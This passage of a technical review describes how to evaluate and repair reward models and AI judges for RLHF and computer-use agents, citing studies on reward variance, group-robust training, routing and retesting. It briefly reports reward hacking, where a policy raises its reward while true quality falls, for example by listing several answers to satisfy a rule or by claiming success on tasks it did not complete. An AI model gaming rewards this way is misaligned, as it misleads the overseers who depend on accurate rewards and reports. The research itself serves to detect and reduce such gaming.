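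*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the size of the differences between them. If the policy's usual answers to a prompt score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but each update makes the best answer only slightly more likely.

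They measure this with reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among a policy's answers to the same prompt. They prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales with the average variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

In their main experiment, a stronger reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answers and made a sixth that ranked everything perfectly but had low reward variance. The perfect model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, 0.94.

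The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the trained model slowly. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. For best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

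The variance of the reward model's scores could also differ between domains. If it gave nearly the same score to every Windows run, the policy would learn little about Windows, even if the runs were ranked correctly. Testers can check for this without labels by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt and comparing the spread of those scores across domains.

The choice of test answers also matters. One of the reward models, trained only on answers from other language models, correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from that source but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, correctly ranked 63.0% and 66.0% respectively. The first would score higher on a test of other models' answers, but reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward rises while true quality falls.

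Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better predictor of improvement by ignoring errors that are unlikely to affect training. Their version doesn't count a ranking as wrong if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average. They tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

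Because these predictions are so weak, a developer who finds a low score in an important domain should probably run a short training trial before relying on an estimate of the harm. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting the results by category. The trial also needs a trusted check of true success in each domain, because the reward alone doesn't show whether a policy has learned to use Windows or only to claim that it did.

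## Improving a weak domain and checking the result

If a training trial shows that a weak domain harms the policy, the developer has to find out why the reward model is weak there. More training data won't help a judge that isn't given the file size it has to check, and a stronger judge will still get low scores if the reference labels are wrong.

### Finding the cause

Four common causes each have a fairly cheap test:

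| Possible cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels | Correct the labels or clarify the labelling rule |
| Missing evidence | A person judges some cases from exactly the input that the judge receives | Add screenshots, files or tools |
| A judge too weak for the task | A stronger judge scores the same cases from the same input | Use a stronger judge or train this one further |
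| Too little training data | Train a copy on half of the domain's data and compare it with the full version | Collect more data from the domain |

Labels and evidence should come first, because a problem with either can distort the other two tests.

More data can help one domain a lot and another hardly at all. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained ordinary reward models on 40,000 and on 400,000 pairs from one general collection, then tested them on the original RewardBench:

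| Base model | Training pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 95.8% | 37.3% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 95.5% | 38.0% | 73.8% | 65.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 89.7% | 50.7% | 74.7% | 57.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 96.6% | 52.4% | 86.7% | 69.5% |

Ten times as much data raised safety accuracy by 12 to 14 points, so 40,000 pairs were probably too few for safety. Hard chat gained less than two points from the extra data but 13 or 14 from the larger base model. Gemma did worse than guessing on hard chat, which suggests it had learned a misleading preference. More of the same data is unlikely to correct that. On reasoning, the extra data helped Mistral by 12 points and Gemma by less than one, so the effect of adding data to one base model may not hold for another.

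### Better training data: OS-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues built their OS-Shepherd reward models mainly to stop cheap judges from accepting false successes. They started from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters.

Human labels were too expensive, so the team collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges that were given different sets of screenshots. They kept a run only if nearly all its verdicts matched, including every verdict from the strongest judges. About 85% of the runs passed, which left 70,000 runs and 96,600 training samples. Each sample included the written reasoning of a judge whose verdict matched the final label. The team deliberately collected failures, which made up 41% of the samples.

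This filter produces cleaner labels, but it discards the runs the strong judges disagree on, which are the ones a weak judge most needs to learn from. If every strong judge accepts the same false success, that run enters the training set with the wrong label.

After learning to imitate these samples, the models still had trouble with false successes. Sun and colleagues inspected cases and concluded that the runs were hard to judge, not mislabelled. They then looked for runs that the model misjudged in its default answer but judged correctly in some of several sampled answers. Reinforcement learning can use such runs because some of the sampled verdicts are correct and can be reinforced.

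They found about 3,100 training runs this way, mostly false successes, and included some ordinary successes so the model wouldn't learn to reject everything. The model wrote eight verdicts for each run. A correct verdict earned 1.0, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and an unusable one earned 0. Accuracy on validation runs rose from about 70% to 77%.

The table compares the models before and after both stages of training:

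| Model | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, hard cases | Failure recall, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

On the hard cases, the 9B model caught 114 of the 198 failures after training, up from 28, but it accepted only 57 of the 86 successes, down from 84. Its accuracy rose by 21 points and its balanced accuracy by 6.

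Much of this change could come from a stricter cut-off. Suppose a judge scores each run internally and accepts every run above a cut-off, and the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. The two recalls then determine the distance between the curves. For the 9B model on the full set, this distance is 2.5 standard deviations before training and 2.2 after. For the 35B model, it is 2.1 both times. The calculation is rough, especially where recall is near 100%, but it gives no sign that the models got better at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues similarly write that the reinforcement learning stage mainly changed which errors the model makes, not how many.

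A stricter cut-off can still be very useful. On the full set, where 43% of runs succeeded, the untrained 9B model's verdicts would give a success rate of 65%, while OS-Shepherd-9B's would give 45%. The 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would also cost only about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, compared with $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. But before building a training set, a developer should probably try a stricter prompt, which might achieve part of the same effect at almost no cost.

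Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix leniency. Sun and colleagues found that general Qwen judges remained lenient at every size from 30 to 397 billion parameters.

The amount of training data from each platform poorly predicted where OS-Shepherd would be weak. Phone runs made up only 5.4% of its samples and desktop runs 50.5%, yet on the three existing benchmarks it agreed with the checkers most on phones and least on the desktop. Its phone data came from a collection built around AndroidWorld, which may have helped, but the order was the same for judges without OS-Shepherd's training.

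A platform's total can also hide where its data came from. Windows accounted for 19% of the verdicts, but 94% of those were on runs from an existing dataset rather than the team's own Windows machines. For the hard cases, Sun and colleagues report accuracy by platform only as an average over judges, so it isn't clear whether the training fixed the weak performance on Windows.

### Group-robust training

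If more data isn't available, the developer can give the existing data from a weak domain more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a domain with 5% of the pairs gets 5% of the weight. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of the worst group. If Lᵢ is the average loss in group i, the objective is

minimise max(L₁, L₂, ..., Lₖ)

The algorithm gives each group a weight qᵢ, with all the weights summing to one. It repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high losses,

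new qᵢ = qᵢ exp(ηLᵢ) / [q₁ exp(ηL₁) + ... + qₖ exp(ηLₖ)]

and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss q₁L₁ + ... + qₖLₖ. The step size η controls how fast the weights change.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. Since exp(0.3) is 1.35 and exp(0.9) is 2.46, the new weights are 1.35/3.81 and 2.46/3.81, or about 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would reach 0.05 and 0.95 after five updates. In practice, the model should improve on the second group, which slows the change in weights.

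Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2019. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), it significantly improves accuracy in the worst group but slightly lowers average accuracy.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted it to training a policy directly on preferences. They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name behind OS-Shepherd. Their method divides each sampled loss by the group's share of the data, so a loss from a group with 5% of the pairs is multiplied by 20. This makes up for how rarely the algorithm samples that group.

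The first experiments tested group-robust training on 300 artificial preference pairs from two groups, and each experiment was repeated 20 times. The comparison was a simpler method that weights each pair in inverse proportion to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, group-robust training had a smaller advantage over the simpler method. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, the simpler method had no effect, while group-robust training still reduced the worst group's loss.

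Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Averaged over five runs, group-robust training gave the worst group a lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary method did. The algorithm moved weight to groups 2 and 5, where the model was weakest before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order above, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions. Japan would then be among the weakest groups despite having the most questions, so collecting equal amounts of data from each country would not have solved the problem.

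The method needs a group label for every training example, so it can't target a hidden subgroup. Ramesh and colleagues warn that it may reduce average performance, and that it has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult. They describe a version that lets the developer trade worst-group performance against the average.

Small groups are easy to overfit. If 50 pairs from a rare domain hold half the weight and 950 common pairs hold the other half, each rare pair counts 19 times as much as a common one. A large model can memorise the 50 pairs, which brings their training loss to nearly zero. The algorithm then moves weight to other groups, even if the model is still poor on new pairs from the rare domain. The developer should therefore also track each group's loss on held-out pairs.

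Wrong labels can give a domain too much weight. If a random 20% of a domain's labels are wrong and the model doesn't memorise them, its average loss on that domain can't fall below about 0.50. The algorithm will keep raising the domain's weight even when the model has nothing more to learn from it.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) presents a method meant to make worst-case training less pessimistic. It minimises regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same possible rewards. The method doesn't use groups, but the same idea might help with noisy domains, because a domain would stop gaining weight once the model was close to the best loss achievable there.

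### Groups without labels

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, train the policy rather than the reward model, and do so without group labels. During training, a classifier sorts the policy's outputs into two groups to maximise the difference in their average rewards. The policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for that difference. The method also penalises drift from the starting policy more strongly on outputs that resemble the better group, which gives the policy more freedom on difficult ones.

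They trained Llama 2 7B with their method and compared the result with PPO using an ordinary drift penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons their method won minus the percentage it lost, with GPT-4 as judge. The last two columns show the result after they removed one part of the method.

| Task | Full method | No penalty for group differences | Ordinary drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
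| Harmful requests | +14.5 | +1.0 | +6.7 |
| Helpfulness | +22.8 | +3.9 | +15.4 |
| Summaries | +16.4 | +4.9 | +8.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the penalty for group differences. Against PPO with no drift penalty, the method lost 32.2% of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts, the kind of text both had trained on, but only 12.8% on summaries of news articles, which were unfamiliar. PPO is prone to unstable training without a drift penalty, so the 12.8% may partly reflect a weak baseline.

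These results don't show whether any named domain improved. The policy can also reduce the penalty by getting worse on the easy group, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

More recent methods define the groups differently or account for more kinds of uncertainty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, so nobody has to label them by topic. *TPO* (2026) allows for uncertainty about the prompts and the preferences as well as the group weights. Where preferences are less certain, it sets a smaller target margin between the chosen and rejected answers, which might limit the harm from wrong labels.

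### Keeping the language model's original knowledge

A reward model can also be weak in unfamiliar domains because reward training damaged features the language model had already learned. Developers usually replace the layer that predicts words with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort those features.

Yang and colleagues keep the word-predicting layer and train it together with the scoring layer. Both use the same hidden states, which are the model's internal representation of the text. In the simplest version, the word-predicting layer learns to produce the preferred answers. The combined loss is

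loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

where α sets the balance between the two.

With Gemma 2B and 400,000 training pairs, the method raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out data from the training source. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. When trained with the method on only 40,000 pairs, the model reached 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, higher than with ordinary training on ten times the data.

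The gains varied by domain in the RewardBench results for Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs. Label smoothing is a simpler method that penalises overconfident scores.

| Training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 50.7% | 74.7% | 57.9% | 68.2% |
| Label smoothing | 94.1% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 72.1% |
| With text loss | 96.7% | 52.4% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 78.3% |

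Adding the text loss improved reasoning by 24.6 points and hard chat by only 1.7. The effect also depends on the details of the method, since another version lowered Gemma's reasoning accuracy from 64.8% to 51.2%. Yang and colleagues tested no models above 10 billion parameters, so the benefit for larger reward models is uncertain.

### Training on many domains

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter verifier for mathematics and dozens of college subjects. The verifier compares an answer with an expert's reference answer. Its training labels were 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B on answers that a policy produced at different stages of reinforcement learning.

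The verifier was used to train policies and compared with a simple rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer. The table shows how often the trained policies answered correctly.

| Reward | Training questions | Mathematics | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Applied sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 20,000 | 58.2% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 23.5% |
| Rule | 100,000 | 51.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 13.4% |
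| Verifier | 20,000 | 63.4% | 30.8% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Verifier | 100,000 | 65.0% | 35.1% | 38.5% | 39.3% | 32.7% |

With more training questions, the policy improved in every field under the verifier and got worse in every field under the rule. The decline may have come from the policy learning to mention several possible answers, which would satisfy the rule. On two datasets the verifier had not trained on, policies trained with the verifier scored 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% under the rule.

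The comparison may favour the verifier, because Qwen2.5-72B both labelled its training data and graded the final test. GPT-4o agreed closely with Qwen's grades, which makes this less worrying. A bigger problem is that Su and colleagues didn't train separate verifiers for single subjects, so the results show that one verifier can be useful across many fields, but not that training on many fields is better than training specialists. The method also requires reference answers, and comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it without one.

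### Routing cases to different reward models

A developer can use several reward models instead of repairing one, and send each prompt to the model that does best in its domain. Published scores allow a rough estimate of the benefit. On RewardBench 2, QRM-Gemma-2-27B has an equal-weight average of 76.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 79.5. If a router sent precise instructions and mathematics to Gemini and everything else to QRM-Gemma, the average would be 84.1, the same as that of the best single model in the 2025 results.

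That estimate assumes the router always identifies the domain correctly. If it sent a random 10% of prompts in each domain to the wrong model, the average would fall to about 82.9. Using the same test scores to choose the better model and to calculate the average also slightly inflates the result, so the developer should test the complete system on new items.

The router should choose a model for each prompt, not for each answer, because two reward models can use different scales. In reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to put the scores on a common scale, or prompts sent to one model may have more influence on training than prompts sent to another.

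Routing can't help if all the available models fail on the same cases. In OSReward, judges from the same model family agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.73, and judges from different families with 0.71, so adding a judge from another company would bring little variety. A specialist trained on the weak domain might help more, but it can do badly if the router sends it cases from other domains, as the Chrome-only World State Model shows.

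### Abstaining or asking a person

A judge can also refer a case to a person instead of giving a verdict. In *CUARewardBench*, requiring three matching votes left 94 of 272 runs undecided, but about nine in ten of the remaining verdicts were correct. If people judged the undecided runs with 95% accuracy, overall accuracy would be about 93%, compared with 83% for an ordinary majority vote.

This is practical for a test set or a small pool of training examples, but reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts. If people had to judge a third of 51,200 runs at ten minutes each, they would need nearly 3,000 hours. The developer could instead leave undecided runs out of training, but if most of them came from Windows, the policy would learn little about Windows.

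Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to give partial credit. Su and colleagues used the verifier's probability that an answer was correct as the reward, so doubtful answers earned less than clearly correct ones. Compared with a reward of 0 or 1, this raised the policy's accuracy on the college subjects by 3.9 points with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 1.9 with another, but lowered it by 0.1 with a third.

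Both approaches depend on the judge being less certain when it is wrong, but judges often agree that a false success is a success. A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts from the weak domain, as well as the doubtful ones.

### Retesting after a repair

A retest starts by scoring fresh items from the repaired domain with both the old and the new reward model. A domain chosen for its low score tends to do better on new items even without a repair, so the gain from the repair should be measured against the old model's score on the same fresh items.

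The fresh items must not overlap with the training data or with the validation data the developer used to choose a model version. Sun and colleagues checked for overlap by using embeddings to compare the meaning of every training instruction with that of every OSReward instruction. They found no pair above their similarity limit of 0.8.

A judge's retest should report success recall and failure recall separately. On the full OSReward set, OS-Shepherd-9B caught about 151 more failures than its starting model but wrongly rejected about 54 more successes. That tradeoff is worthwhile for filtering training data when successful runs are plentiful, but not when they are rare and the agent needs every example.

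The developer should also retest every other domain. For Mistral 7B, label smoothing raised the RewardBench average by 3.9 points and reasoning accuracy by 21.8, but lowered safety accuracy by 7.2. A developer who checked only reasoning and the average would have missed the loss. Deciding beforehand how large a drop is acceptable in each domain makes it harder to excuse one afterwards. Each domain's test set needs enough items to detect a drop of that size.

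Finally, the developer should train the policy with the repaired reward model, collect the policy's new outputs in every domain, and have people label a sample, because a repair that works on the old policy's answers may not work on the new one's. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scored two of the policy's answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As training continued, the two scores became more alike, so the reward model was less able to tell the answers apart.

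One method tries to restore a reward model's ability to tell the policy's new answers apart, without using new labels. Each training step first finds a small change to the reward model that would spread out its scores on those answers. It then calculates the ordinary loss on the old labelled pairs with that change applied, and uses the result to update the original model. This gives more influence to old pairs that also help separate the new answers. But larger differences between scores don't guarantee that the better answer scores higher, so fresh labels are still needed.

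Dou and colleagues retrained the reward model and the policy over several rounds. The table shows GPT-4's comparisons of the policy from each round with the starting policy.

| Task | Round 1 wins | Round 2 wins | Round 3 wins | Round 4 wins | Round 5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | not reported |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | not reported |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

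The win rate fell in the last round of every task, and human judges found the same pattern. The best round also differed between tasks. Stopping after round 3 would have missed the best summaries, but continuing to round 4 would have made the policy less helpful. Testing new outputs after each round, separately for each domain, shows when further training has started to make the policy worse.
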